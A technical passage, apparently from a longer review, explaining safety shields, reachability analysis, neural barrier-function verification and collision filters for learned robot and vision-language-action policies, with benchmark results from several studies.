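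A proof about trajectories addresses only part of the standard, which also covers the reliability of the equipment that carries out each safety function, such as an emergency stop or speed monitoring. Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* reports that Part 1 requires more than twenty safety functions, compared with a few in the 2011 edition. Each has a performance level, a grade for how rarely it may fail dangerously. The sensor maker SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the new edition sets this level for each function based on the risk, whereas the old one often required the same level for all of them. An engineer using one of these shields as a safety function must therefore also show that the cameras, computer and brakes are reliable enough.

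### Simulating the fallback from the next state

Model predictive shielding applies the same principle to any robot that has a simulator and a backup policy. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The shield predicts the state that the learned policy's action would lead to and simulates the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated robot safely reaches a state it can remain in, such as a standstill, the real robot executes the learned policy's action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The induction proof is essentially the same as before.

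When the braking car is travelling at 20 m/s and the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, the simulation gives a threshold of 35.2 metres. Feng and colleagues' train condition gives the same threshold, but the simulation doesn't require anyone to derive a formula.

A backup policy that only brakes may stop the robot in front of an obstacle that it could have driven around. Banerjee and colleagues measure this lost performance as recovery regret. For each state where the backup takes over, they take the best achievable return and subtract the return from taking the backup's action once and then acting optimally. They then average these differences over all states, counting states without an intervention as zero.

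Their dynamic version replaces the backup's action with a short plan. A planner searches through sequences of n + 1 actions, a₀ to aₙ, and only considers those that pass through states from which the backup policy could still save the robot. Among these, it picks the sequence with the highest value of

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ),

where Q is the learning policy's own estimate of the rewards that follow. The robot executes the first action and then repeats the whole procedure. If the planner finds no valid sequence, the backup policy takes over as before, so the safety proof still applies. On 13 benchmarks, the dynamic version intervened 76% less often than the original and earned 29% higher returns. Regret falls exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, but the computing time grows exponentially too.

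Both versions assume that the simulator predicts the next state exactly. That is reasonable for a car and a wall, but nobody can predict exactly what a person will do. Thumm and Althoff's shield instead checks everything the person could do, which is safer but makes the arm stop more often.

According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, predictive safety filters also replace the fixed backup policy with a search. At each step, a solver looks for a trajectory that ends in a small set of states known to be safe. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) extends this to policies that propose several manoeuvres with different probabilities. If a policy could pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, averaging the two paths would lead straight at the pedestrian. The filter therefore compares its trajectory with the whole distribution instead of a single reference.

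### Slowing down without leaving the path

The 2022 shield is hard to use with diffusion policies, which produce an action chunk by repeatedly refining random numbers. The shield takes a single goal where the arm comes to rest, but a chunk contains many closely spaced waypoints, so the arm would have to stop at each one or skip most of them.

In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) compute one smooth trajectory through the waypoints the arm is about to execute. The shield runs checks up to 1,000 times per second and can brake the arm along this trajectory. Braking this way keeps the arm on the path the policy intended, whereas a filter that pushes the arm aside can take it into situations unlike the policy's training data. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities, so a slow or stationary arm does not look unfamiliar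 to it.

They tested the method on a real arm in three tasks: sorting blocks while a person reaches into the same area, taking blocks from a moving hand, and putting a fork into a mouth. The measured feeding trials used a printed face with a cut-out mouth, and they tried the task separately with a real person. Across 30 trials per task and policy, the average success rate was 79% without the shield and 80% with it, while the rate of safe success rose from 0% to 80%.

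The jump in safe success partly reflects how Römer and colleagues define a violation. They count one whenever the arm has too much energy while the space it could reach overlaps the space the person could reach, even if the arm and the person never touch. The shield enforces this same condition, so zero violations mainly confirm that it worked as designed. The more informative result is that the policies still completed their tasks, though 30 trials are too few to detect a small drop in task success.

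In the sorting task, a barrier filter succeeded in 43% of trials and path-consistent braking in 80%, a gap of 11 trials out of 30 that is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was much larger in simulation, at 4% against about 70%. But in the same simulations, computing the braking method's smooth trajectories in joint angles lowered the average success rate from the original controller's 91% to 70%, even with the shield switched off. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the drop on the hardest task to small errors in converting gripper positions to joint angles.

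Braking along the path works well when the obstacle is a person who will soon move away. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm waits in front of it indefinitely unless a planner supplies a new path. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work.

### When stopping does not help

A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The induction proof still works for these machines if the fallback ends in another condition that they can maintain indefinitely, such as circling in clear airspace. But that fallback is itself a controller, and showing that it succeeds is much harder than calculating a braking time. Stopping can be the wrong reaction even for an arm, because a gripper that has trapped a hand against the table keeps pressing on it after it stops. Thumm and colleagues therefore added a separate reaction that relieves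 the pressure within 100 milliseconds.

ISO 10218-2 (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025) does not settle these cases either. Its scope excludes airborne robots, medical uses and the healthcare of a person, which would probably include a robot that feeds a patient.

Stops also take time, as the 59% in the table shows, and a fallback cannot correct a robot that is safely doing the wrong thing. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint. The car completed 44% of its missions both with and without a Simplex layer, because that layer checked only for driving hazards. The success rate rose to 73% when a monitor also predicted whether the mission was still achievable and rejected commands that would make it fail.

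The most serious objection to using an arm around people is that the system may fail to detect someone. Thumm and colleagues located people with a motion-tracking system in a laboratory, and they write that laser scanners or depth cameras could do the same. If a camera misses someone, the shield has no capsule for that person, and its checks pass as if the space were empty. To guard against this, a shield can treat every hidden area as if a person were standing at its edge. With the numbers above, an arm moving at full speed would then have to stay 61 centimetres from the edge of any cupboard that someone could be standing behind.

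## Barriers that are themselves neural networks

The braking car's margin, h = d − v²/(2b), took one line of algebra to find. Usually nobody has such a formula for a drone that has to tilt before it can change direction, or for an arm whose elbow and gripper can hit different things. A computer can calculate a barrier if the robot has only a few state variables. For more complex robots, engineers train a neural network to serve as the barrier and then have to check that network. Software can do this if the network is small and the robot's equations of motion are known. For hazards such as spilling, the equations are learned as well, so a proof would apply only to the learned model.

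### The smallest margin the robot will ever have

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for computing the states from which a robot can stay safe. It starts from a margin function ℓ(x), which is negative in every state that counts as a failure. For the car, ℓ is the distance d to the wall. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur from x onwards if the robot behaves as safely as possible:

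V(x) = max over all policies of min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t)).

The car's safest policy is full braking, which brings it to rest at a distance of d − v²/(2b). So V equals the margin h from the introduction. The set V ≥ 0 contains every state from which the robot can avoid failure, so no valid barrier can have a larger safe set.

For a robot that acts in discrete steps, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, give the equation

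V(x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over actions a of V(next state) }.

A computer can solve the equation by starting with V = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until V stops changing. In the grid example from the section on shields, let ℓ = d − 1, which is negative once the car has hit the wall. The value of state (3, 3) starts at 2, then falls to 0 after one pass and −1 after two. The second pass therefore shows that the state is unsafe, as it did in the elimination. A shield records only whether V is negative, while the value function also records by how much the robot clears the obstacle.

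A filter can use V as its barrier. The equation implies that V(x) is never larger than the best value the robot can reach in the next step. So in a safe state, some action satisfies V(next state) ≥ V(x) ≥ λV(x) for any λ between 0 and 1, which is the barrier condition for a robot that acts in steps.

As with a shield, the drawback is the size of the table. With 100 values per state variable and four bytes per entry, the table takes 4 megabytes for a car with three state variables and 4 terabytes for a drone that moves only in a vertical plane, which has six.

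### Why a low training loss is not a proof

A neural barrier replaces the table with a network B(x) that takes the state and outputs one number. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, train such networks on randomly sampled states. Their loss function penalises the network if

- B is not clearly positive at a sample from the safe starting states,
- B is not clearly negative at a sample from the forbidden states, or
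- no available action satisfies the barrier condition at a sample.

If the loss is zero, these conditions hold at the samples, but they may fail in between. Suppose training for the car, with brakes of 8 m/s² and speeds up to 20 m/s, produces

B(d, v) = d − 0.625v − 1.25 · max(0, v − 10).

This looks like a good barrier. The exact border of the safe set is d = v²/16, and B = 0 matches it at 0, 10 and 20 m/s. Between those speeds, B = 0 is at a slightly greater distance than the car needs to stop, so the car can stop from every state with B ≥ 0.

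But B violates the barrier condition. On its border at speeds below 10 m/s, full braking gives B' = −v + 0.625 · 8 = 5 − v, which is negative above 5 m/s. Between 10 and 20 m/s, it gives B' = 15 − v, which is negative above 15 m/s. At 9 m/s on the border, the filter would find no action that keeps B from falling. If the training samples near the border all had speeds of 0 to 5 or 11 to 15 m/s, the violation would not show up in the loss.

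Denser sampling solves the problem with two state variables, but with six, a million evenly spaced samples give only ten values per variable. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) checked 24 neural barriers for systems with two to six state variables and proved 7 of them invalid. These were benchmark networks, so the share may differ elsewhere.

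### Checking every linear piece

The term max(0, v − 10) in the example is a ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such neurons is a linear function of the state as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the state space divides into pieces, each with a constant gradient of B. Forward invariance depends only on what happens at the border B = 0, so a verifier only has to check the pieces that the border crosses.

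The car's network has two such pieces. If B falls by s for each additional m/s of speed, full braking satisfies the condition when 8s ≥ v. The slope therefore has to be at least 10/8 = 1.25 on the lower piece and 20/8 = 2.5 on the upper one. The network

B(d, v) = d − 1.25v − 1.25 · max(0, v − 10)

meets both requirements and is a valid barrier. However, it demands 37.5 metres at 20 m/s, although 25 would be enough. With n equal pieces, the distance is 25 · (1 + 1/n) metres, so ten pieces bring it down to 27.5. A larger network can therefore be less cautious, but it has more pieces to check.

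SEEV automates this check for robots with more state variables:

1. It takes one state where B is positive and one where B is negative. Somewhere on the line between them B is zero, which gives a first piece on the border.
2. It flips one neuron at a time between on and off to find the neighbouring pieces, and keeps those that the border also crosses. It repeats this until no new pieces turn up.
3. On each piece, it checks that the border stays out of the forbidden states and that some available action satisfies the barrier condition. It tries quick tests first and calls a slower, exact solver only if they fail.
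4. Where several pieces meet, B has no single gradient. There it checks that some action takes the robot into one of the pieces without B falling below zero.

If a check fails, the state where it failed joins the training data, and training continues.

The number of pieces grows quickly. For a spacecraft docking problem with six state variables, a network with four layers of eight neurons had 6,371 pieces on its border. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss that is lower when neighbouring border states switch on the same neurons. This reduced the count to 627 without shrinking the safe set. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, training without this term failed because verification ran out of time.

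Step 4 can require the most computation, because n pieces that meet at one point form 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, or 1,023 for ten pieces. Ren and colleagues prove that checking the pieces one at a time is enough if the robot's controller is already fixed. Their condition holds exactly when the set is forward invariant, so a violation proves that the barrier is invalid. They point out that the older test is stricter than necessary in practice, so a network that fails it may still be valid.

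### Bounding the network and splitting what fails

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as tanh, have no linear pieces to list, so verifiers divide the state space into regions and calculate bounds that hold throughout each region.

A slightly cautious barrier for the same car is h = d − v²/12. Under full braking, h' = −v + 4v/3. For speeds between 6 and 12 m/s, the first term is at least −12 and the second at least 8, so h' is at least −4. This bound is too weak for a proof, so the verifier splits the range. From 9 to 12 m/s, the bound is −12 + 12 = 0, which suffices. From 6 to 9 m/s, the bound is −1, which is still too weak, but both halves of that range pass after one more split.

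The bound was weak because it combined the worst cases of the two terms, which occur at different speeds. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem by using linear functions as bounds instead of constants. In the example, the two terms then add up to v/3, which is at least 2 over the whole range, so no split is needed. For a network, they calculate linear bounds on B and its gradient layer by layer and combine them with linear bounds on the robot's motion.

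The regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. If the bounds prove the condition on a simplex, the verifier goes to the next one. If they prove a violation, the barrier is invalid. Otherwise, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks the pieces. On one benchmark, verifying a network with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for the general-purpose solver dReal. For a cart balancing a pole, verifying a network of the same size took three million regions and 36 minutes.

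*Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, by a different team (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), calculates tighter bounds on the slope of each tanh neuron. Their tool, LightCROWN, covers the border with boxes and splits those that fail. For a drone in a vertical plane, it certified at most 92.8% of the boxes on the border, up from 37.5% with the standard bounds. This percentage doesn't measure how safe the barrier is, because a robot may reach the border most often in the boxes that weren't certified.

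LightCROWN also finds the border by comparing the signs of B at the corners of each box, so it misses a border that enters and leaves through the same face. The paper rules this out by assuming that B is nearly monotonic within each box, but the drone's grid has only six boxes per dimension, which may be too coarse for that assumption to hold.

These examples show the range of results. The teams used different computers and different networks, so the times are only roughly comparable.

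| Method | System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEV | Aircraft avoiding a tree | 3 | 4 layers of 16 | 0.65 s | Valid |
| SEEV | Spacecraft docking | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | 60 s | Valid |
| SEEV | Abstract benchmark | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | 22 s | Valid |
| Ren and colleagues | Abstract benchmark | 3 | 2 layers of 96 | 5.5 h | Valid |
| Ren and colleagues | Abstract benchmark | 6 | 2 layers of 12 | 8.6 h | Invalid |
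| Vertovec and colleagues | Abstract benchmark | 2 | 128, 256 and 128 | 145 s | Valid |
| LightCROWN | Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8 | 15 min | 92.8% of boxes certified |

The largest network in the table has only 512 neurons. The number of state variables matters for the proof, but the size of the policy does not. A six-joint arm has twelve state variables, not counting those for the objects around it.

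### A filter network built from a verified barrier

Engineers can also verify the barrier first and build the network afterwards. ShieldNN (Ferlez et al., 2020) does this for a car-like vehicle with limited steering. It starts from a barrier function derived by hand for a standard model of the vehicle. Software checks that the steering limits always leave a permitted action, then constructs a ReLU network whose corrections stay within the permitted range.

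A robot in front of a flat wall shows why this is possible. The barrier filter limits its speed towards the wall to αd, so it turns a proposed speed u into the smaller of u and αd, which equals

u − max(0, u − αd).

This is already a network with one ReLU neuron. The network can approximate a curved limit with straight segments that stay on the safe side of the curve. The filter then needs no optimisation while the robot is running, and the proof for the barrier also applies to the filter. However, the method requires a barrier that someone can derive and verify, and no such barrier was available for the more complex robots.

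### Hazards that geometry does not describe

All of these methods need equations of motion and a definition of failure in terms of the state. Neither is available for an arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The bag changes shape, the sweets slide inside it, and no distance formula describes a spill.

A latent safety filter learns the missing parts from recorded camera images and robot actions. An encoder network compresses the current images into a list of numbers z, called the latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from z and an action. Together, these two networks form a world model. People label recorded images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a third network learns a margin function ℓ(z) from these labels. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximately solves the reachability equation, producing a fallback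 policy and a value function Q(z, a), which estimates how safe the robot can remain after taking action a.

Earlier latent filters switch to a fallback policy when Q for the original policy's action falls below a small threshold. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a filter that makes small corrections instead, as a barrier filter does, and found two obstacles.

One problem is that when ℓ is a network trained on yes-or-no labels, its output is nearly the same for all safe states and then drops abruptly. Q inherits this shape, so it rates almost all actions as equally safe until just before the spill. To counter this, training can include a penalty for steep changes in ℓ between safe and failed examples, which requires no additional labels. In a simulated driving task, the penalty cut the largest jump in ℓ between two steps by 86%.

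They support this change with a theorem. Let L_ℓ and L_V be the greatest steepness of the margin and of the value function, γ the discount factor, and L_f the largest factor by which two nearby states can move apart in one step under the same action. If γL_f < 1, then

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f) }.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a smooth value function requires a smooth margin, but their theorem gives only an upper bound, so it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient, not necessary. The theorem also makes the demanding assumption that nearby states move apart by no more than about 1% per step when γ = 0.99. Sweets about to fall out of a bag probably move apart much faster.

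The other obstacle is the training data. Training usually explores only the actions of the fallback policy, which may never grasp the bag. Q is then unreliable for the actions that the task policy proposes. Nakamura and colleagues therefore take half of the training data from the task policy.

The filter samples thousands of actions, discards those that lower the safety value too quickly, and executes the remaining action closest to the policy's choice. This takes about 10 milliseconds for 7,600 samples. If no sample passes, the fallback policy acts.

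### The bag that stayed on the table

The bag experiment used a real arm and a policy that Nakamura and colleagues had deliberately trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions with every filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift | Lifted without spilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier with the abrupt margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
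| Barrier with the smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but safe success stayed at 38%. In effect, it replaced 37 spills with 37 bags left on the table. The smoother barrier raised safe success to 80% by guiding the gripper to a better grasp. From the position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, the smoother barrier succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with two for the switching filter.

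All 12 of its remaining stalls occurred at one starting position, where the policy sometimes chose a safe grasp and sometimes an unsafe one. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter occasionally pushed the arm into situations that the policy had not encountered in training. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, a barrier trained without the task policy's data behaved erratically and allowed spills in 20% of trials. Both changes therefore seem to matter.

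### Filters that take instructions

The bag filter covers only one hazard. To make the robot avoid a wine bottle as well, someone has to label new images and train another filter. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried to remove this need with a single filter that takes the safety rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter gets its latent state from π0.5, a VLA model that processes the images, the sentence and the robot's joint readings together.

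In simulation, the filter clearly responded to the sentence. When a scene contained two objects and the rule named one of them, an arm steered towards the named object touched it in 26% of runs, while an arm steered towards the other object touched that one in 74%. With objects that were not in the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, a much smaller difference.

It was much less effective at preventing collisions. In a pick-and-place task, the collision rate fell from 76% to 46%, but the success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%.

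In these figures, a run can count as a success even if it includes a collision. In the pick-and-place task, the unfiltered controller succeeded in every run and avoided collisions in 24% of them, so it succeeded without a collision 24% of the time. With the filter, the published rates are consistent with anything from 0% to 40%, so the filter may have raised or lowered the rate of collision-free success.

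Poor vision explains only part of the problem. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the filter the exact positions of all objects, the success rate in the pick-and-place task rose to 60%, but the collision rate was still 46%. The filter did better at stacking three blocks in a prescribed order. The unfiltered controller was designed to always reach for the wrong block. With the filter, the arm grasped only correct blocks in 80% of runs and completed the stack in 52%.

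A general filter also needs a general way to recognise failures during training. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could label the failures. The most accurate of eleven models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of failures and 95% of safe scenes. Several others classified almost every scene as safe. They concluded that these models were not yet reliable enough and used exact distances from the simulator instead.

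### What a proof in latent space would cover

When one neural network guards another, the guard may need its own guard, and so on. This regress stops for a robot with known equations of motion, because the barrier is small, its input is the robot's state, and a verifier can check it against the equations. The equations are also only a model, as in the example of the car on the wet road. But their quantities are physical, so an engineer can measure the car's braking and use the lower value in the proof.

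Even if a verifier proved that Q is a perfect barrier for the world model, the proof would cover only predicted latent states. It would guarantee that real sweets stay in the bag only if those predictions were right, and nobody can check them by measuring latent numbers on the table. The latent state may also lack information needed to detect a failure. If a sweet rolls behind the bag where neither camera can see it, the images look the same as if nothing had spilled, and no filter that uses only z can tell the difference. Nakamura and colleagues assume that every failure is visible in the images. They also state that their reliance on learned components precludes formal safety guarantees, which they call an important direction for future work.

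The argument for these filters is that the alternative is often no filter. Nobody has a verified barrier for spilling, but in the bag experiment a filter without a proof prevented every spill in 60 trials. By the calculation from the introduction, the true spill rate for the same bag, policy and three starting positions is below 5% with 95% probability.

Engineers can calibrate the filter's threshold in a similar way. Suppose they record 99 unfiltered runs that end in a spill. For each run, they note the lowest safety value the filter calculated while there was still time to react, then set the threshold to the highest of these 99 values. If the next run that would end in a spill happens under the same conditions, the chance that its safety value never falls to the threshold in time is at most 1%. This bound holds no matter how inaccurate the world model is, because the calculation uses only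 the filter's outputs and the actual outcomes.

The calibration suits a switching filter best, because the robot behaves exactly as in the recorded runs until the first intervention. After that, the fallback policy is in control, and the 99 runs don't show whether it can prevent the spill, so engineers have to test that separately. A bad world model also raises the threshold, so the filter intervenes in many runs that would have gone well, and the robot leaves the bag on the table.

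## Collision filters on vision-language-action models

The spilled sweets in the previous section had no geometric description, but VLA models also cause simpler accidents, such as knocking over a glass while reaching for a bowl. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) reports that π0.5 completes 96.6% of the standard LIBERO tasks but has a safety score of only 77.6%. A barrier filter with a hand-written margin can handle such collisions once it has the obstacle's position and shape. VLA models work from camera images, so other networks have to supply that geometry. In simulation, these filters prevent most collisions, but the corrected arm often fails to finish its task.

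### One command through AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced a filter called AEGIS that works with an existing VLA model without retraining it. Suppose the instruction is to put a bowl on a cabinet, and a red milk carton stands in the way. At the start, the software locates the carton:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and outputs the name of the one object most likely to obstruct the arm, here "red milk carton".
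2. A detector, Grounding DINO, searches the image for that phrase. The software keeps the box with the highest confidence.
3. Depth readings from two cameras turn the box into a cloud of points in space. The software removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the centre, then everything except the largest cluster.
4. A solver computes the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points.

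A barrier program then checks every command, 20 times per second. It represents the gripper as an ellipsoid measuring 12 by 24 by 22 centimetres and places a plane against its surface. The margin h is the distance from this plane to the carton's ellipsoid, so the plane separates the two ellipsoids as long as h is positive. The program can tilt the plane as the gripper moves, which keeps h close to the true distance.

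The barrier gain is 10 per second. If the policy commands 0.2 m/s straight towards the carton, the filter leaves the command unchanged until the gap is less than 2 centimetres. At 1 centimetre, it halves the speed. The correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if the first stage finds the right object and the two ellipsoids fully enclose the gripper and the obstacle. Step 3 can violate the second condition. For example, the obstacle might be an upright can, 20 centimetres tall and 8 wide, with measured points spread evenly over its side. Discarding the farthest 20% of the points removes the top and bottom 2 centimetres. The smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points reaches almost 4 centimetres above the can, but the can's top rim sticks out of it by 6 millimetres. The filter therefore makes the gripper climb higher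 than necessary over the middle of the can and leaves the rim partly unprotected.

### What SafeLIBERO measures

Objects in the original LIBERO scenes rarely get in the arm's way, so Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, which adds an obstacle to 16 of the tasks, either close to the target object or in the arm's path. A full test runs 50 episodes in each of the 32 scenes, or 1,600 in total. A collision does not end an episode, so an arm can knock over the obstacle and still complete the task.

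With π0.5 as the policy, AEGIS raised the share of collision-free episodes from 17.1% to 68.9% and task success from 57.8% to 67.5%. In an easier setting, where the policy could move the gripper but not rotate it, the collision-free share rose from 18.7% to 77.85%, the headline figure on the *VLSA* project page.

The filter improved task success because, Hu and colleagues explain, an obstacle the arm has knocked over often blocks or hides the target. But success on the longest tasks fell from 54.3% to 46.3% in the full setting. They also ran the filter on a real arm, but show the results only in a video.

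Hu and colleagues' metrics do not include safe success, the share of episodes that succeed without a collision. Since 68.9% of episodes were collision-free and 67.5% were successful, safe success could be anywhere from 36% to 67.5%. Another team later ran the published code, using a different model to name the hazard, and measured safe success at 49.75%.

### Five ellipsoids and a moving hazard

AEGIS guards only the gripper, so the forearm can still sweep a glass off the table. It also computes the hazard's position only once, at the start. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the AEGIS pipeline but changes both behaviors.

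The filter encloses the gripper, the wrist and the forearm in five ellipsoids, three of them along the forearm. Each ellipsoid adds one constraint to the barrier program. The software follows the hazard by optical flow, tracking a grid of image points on it from frame to frame, and shifts the hazard's ellipsoid every quarter of a second. The size and orientation of that ellipsoid stay fixed, and the software assumes the hazard does not change height.

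The filter was tested on SafeLIBERO and on a new benchmark with six conditions. In one condition the hazard stands still. In the others it moves at 50 mm/s, either circling, shuttling back and forth, or moving away by 50, 150 or 300 mm. Each condition has 624 episodes. An episode counts as a collision if the hazard shifts by more than 1 mm from where it should be. OSCBF, the comparison filter, corrects motor torques instead of gripper motions and represents the arm as a set of spheres.

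| Filter | Collisions, six conditions | Task success, six conditions | Safe success, six conditions | Collisions, SafeLIBERO | Safe success, SafeLIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.62% | 62.93% | 29.35% | 83.44% | 15.06% |
| OSCBF | 48.96% | 65.17% | 41.88% | 66.88% | 27.88% |
| AEGIS | 35.74% | 62.55% | 44.90% | 30.75% | 49.75% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | 27.27% | 61.38% | 50.43% | 27.00% | 51.69% |

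In the six conditions, the new filter had significantly fewer collisions than AEGIS, but its lead in safe success was not statistically significant. The gap between the new filter and OSCBF is weak evidence about correcting torques, because OSCBF's spheres do not reach the open fingertips and nobody tuned it for these tasks. When Agarwal and Raghunathan enclosed the hazard in a sphere instead of the fitted ellipsoid, OSCBF's collision rate in the 300-millimetre condition was 25.80%, not significantly different from their own filter's 22.44%.

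Ablations that changed one part at a time show where the improvement comes from. With stationary hazards, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the collision rate from 31.31% to 25.19%. In the 300-millimetre condition, the collision rate was 30.29% when the hazard's ellipsoid stayed at its starting position. Running the detector again at regular intervals lowered the rate only to 30.13%, because the software rejected any new position more than 50 millimetres from the last accepted one and so discarded correct detections after a large movement.

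In a test on a small physical arm, a person carried the hazard across the arm's path. The arm touched it in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without. If the filter had no effect, a difference this large would arise in about 1% of such experiments, though a person cannot move the hazard in exactly the same way each time. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without. These counts imply that it completed the task without touching the hazard in 8 to 11 episodes with the filter and 2 to 5 without.

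### Why collisions remain despite the theorem

Agarwal and Raghunathan explain that the guarantee that the barrier program keeps the arm in a forward invariant set assumes a stationary hazard, exact positions and shapes, and a program that has a solution at every instant. Their deployed system relaxes all of these assumptions (the hazard moved in 27% of episodes, for example), so they present the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

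Some of the departures are small. The arm holds each command for 0.05 seconds, so with a gain of 10 the product αT is 0.5, well within the limit of 1 derived in the section on barrier filters. The program also has no term for the hazard's own velocity, so by the formula in that section, a hazard approaching at 50 mm/s can get 5 mm past the border. It moves another 12.5 mm between tracking updates, which happen every fifth control step, but updating at every step made no measurable difference.

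The error in the hazard's estimated position is much larger. Optical flow misplaced the centre of the ellipsoid by almost 50 millimetres, and the filter may not react until the gap is about 20 millimetres. The ellipsoids are large enough to absorb part of this error. In a test with stationary hazards, the filter kept 92% of its benefit when the ellipsoid was shifted by 25 millimetres, and 73% when it was shifted by 50 millimetres.

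Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to perception, including misidentified obstacles and point clouds trimmed too aggressively. Later ablations by Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest that perception is only part of the explanation. Giving their filter the hazard's exact shape and motion reduced collisions in the 300-millimetre condition only from 22.44% to 18.43%.

The arm itself accounts for some of the rest. No ellipsoid covers the elbow or the upper arm. The forearm is guarded, but its motion is uncertain because the policy specifies only the gripper's motion, and a seven-joint arm can produce the same gripper motion with different elbow movements. The filter assumes the movement with the smallest joint velocities, but the simulated arm's controller may produce another.

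When the program has no solution, the software executes the policy's original command. This is a poor fallback because the filter stops correcting the arm when a collision is most likely. Standing still satisfies every constraint as long as all margins are positive, so the program can lack a solution only when a margin is already negative, for instance because the hazard has moved into a guarded ellipsoid. An emergency stop would be safer in most cases, though it would not help if the hazard kept moving towards the arm. The ablations do not show how many collisions each of these causes accounts for.

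The 1-millimetre criterion also counts episodes in which the robot never touched the hazard. With the filter on, only 48% of the flagged episodes included such contact. In some of the others, the arm may have pushed a different object into the hazard. If only contacts count as collisions, the collision rate is 53.85% without a filter, 23.61% with AEGIS and 13.17% with the new filter, so the ranking is unchanged.

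### Finding the target instead of the hazard

AEGIS uses a vision-language model to identify one hazard and ignores everything else on the table. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter, KNOWS, that instead treats every movable object as an obstacle except the policy's target. KNOWS identifies that target using information from inside the policy.

A VLA model like π0.5 contains many attention heads, small units that weight parts of the image by their relevance to the output. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four episodes and found a few that concentrate on the object the gripper is approaching. Their filter uses one of these heads. At each step, it adds up the head's attention on each object over the last few frames and divides the total by the object's area in the image, so that large objects have no advantage. If one object scores clearly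 higher than the rest, the filter does not treat it as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as one, including the target.

Reading the attention takes only 0.8 milliseconds because the policy already computes it. A separate network tracks the objects at every step. In total, the filter takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step.

Park and colleagues added a third level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves adversarially for 1.5 seconds. As a stand-in for AEGIS, they used a filter that is given the obstacle's exact initial position and never updates it. Averaged over the four suites, the stand-in collided in 71% of the episodes with moving obstacles, and KNOWS in 27%. The safe success rate was 26% for the stand-in and 56% for KNOWS. With stationary obstacles, the stand-in did slightly better than KNOWS, which had to find the obstacles itself. The stand-in collided in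 21% of these episodes against 27% for KNOWS, and its safe success rate was 59% against 57%.

The design makes the filter depend on the policy it is supposed to correct. If the policy mistakes a wine glass for the mug it should pick up, it will probably attend to the glass, and the filter will then exempt the glass. A separate model given the instruction could still identify the glass as a hazard. Park and colleagues expect weaker policies to produce less reliable attention maps.

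The paper describes its margin as practical rather than as a formal certificate of separation, which seems too modest. The margin is the sum of the two ellipsoids' signed distances from a plane, and if that sum is not negative, some parallel plane separates them. The approximations are in the linearised constraint, the tracking and the unguarded arm, not in the margin formula.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) builds the constraint into how the policy generates actions. On one SafeLIBERO suite, this method avoided collisions in an average of 84% of episodes, compared with 75% for AEGIS. The success rates are not comparable, because Hu and colleagues stopped every episode in that suite after 300 steps, while English, Zheng and Ewetz's episodes took more than 300 steps on average in four of its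 eight scenes.

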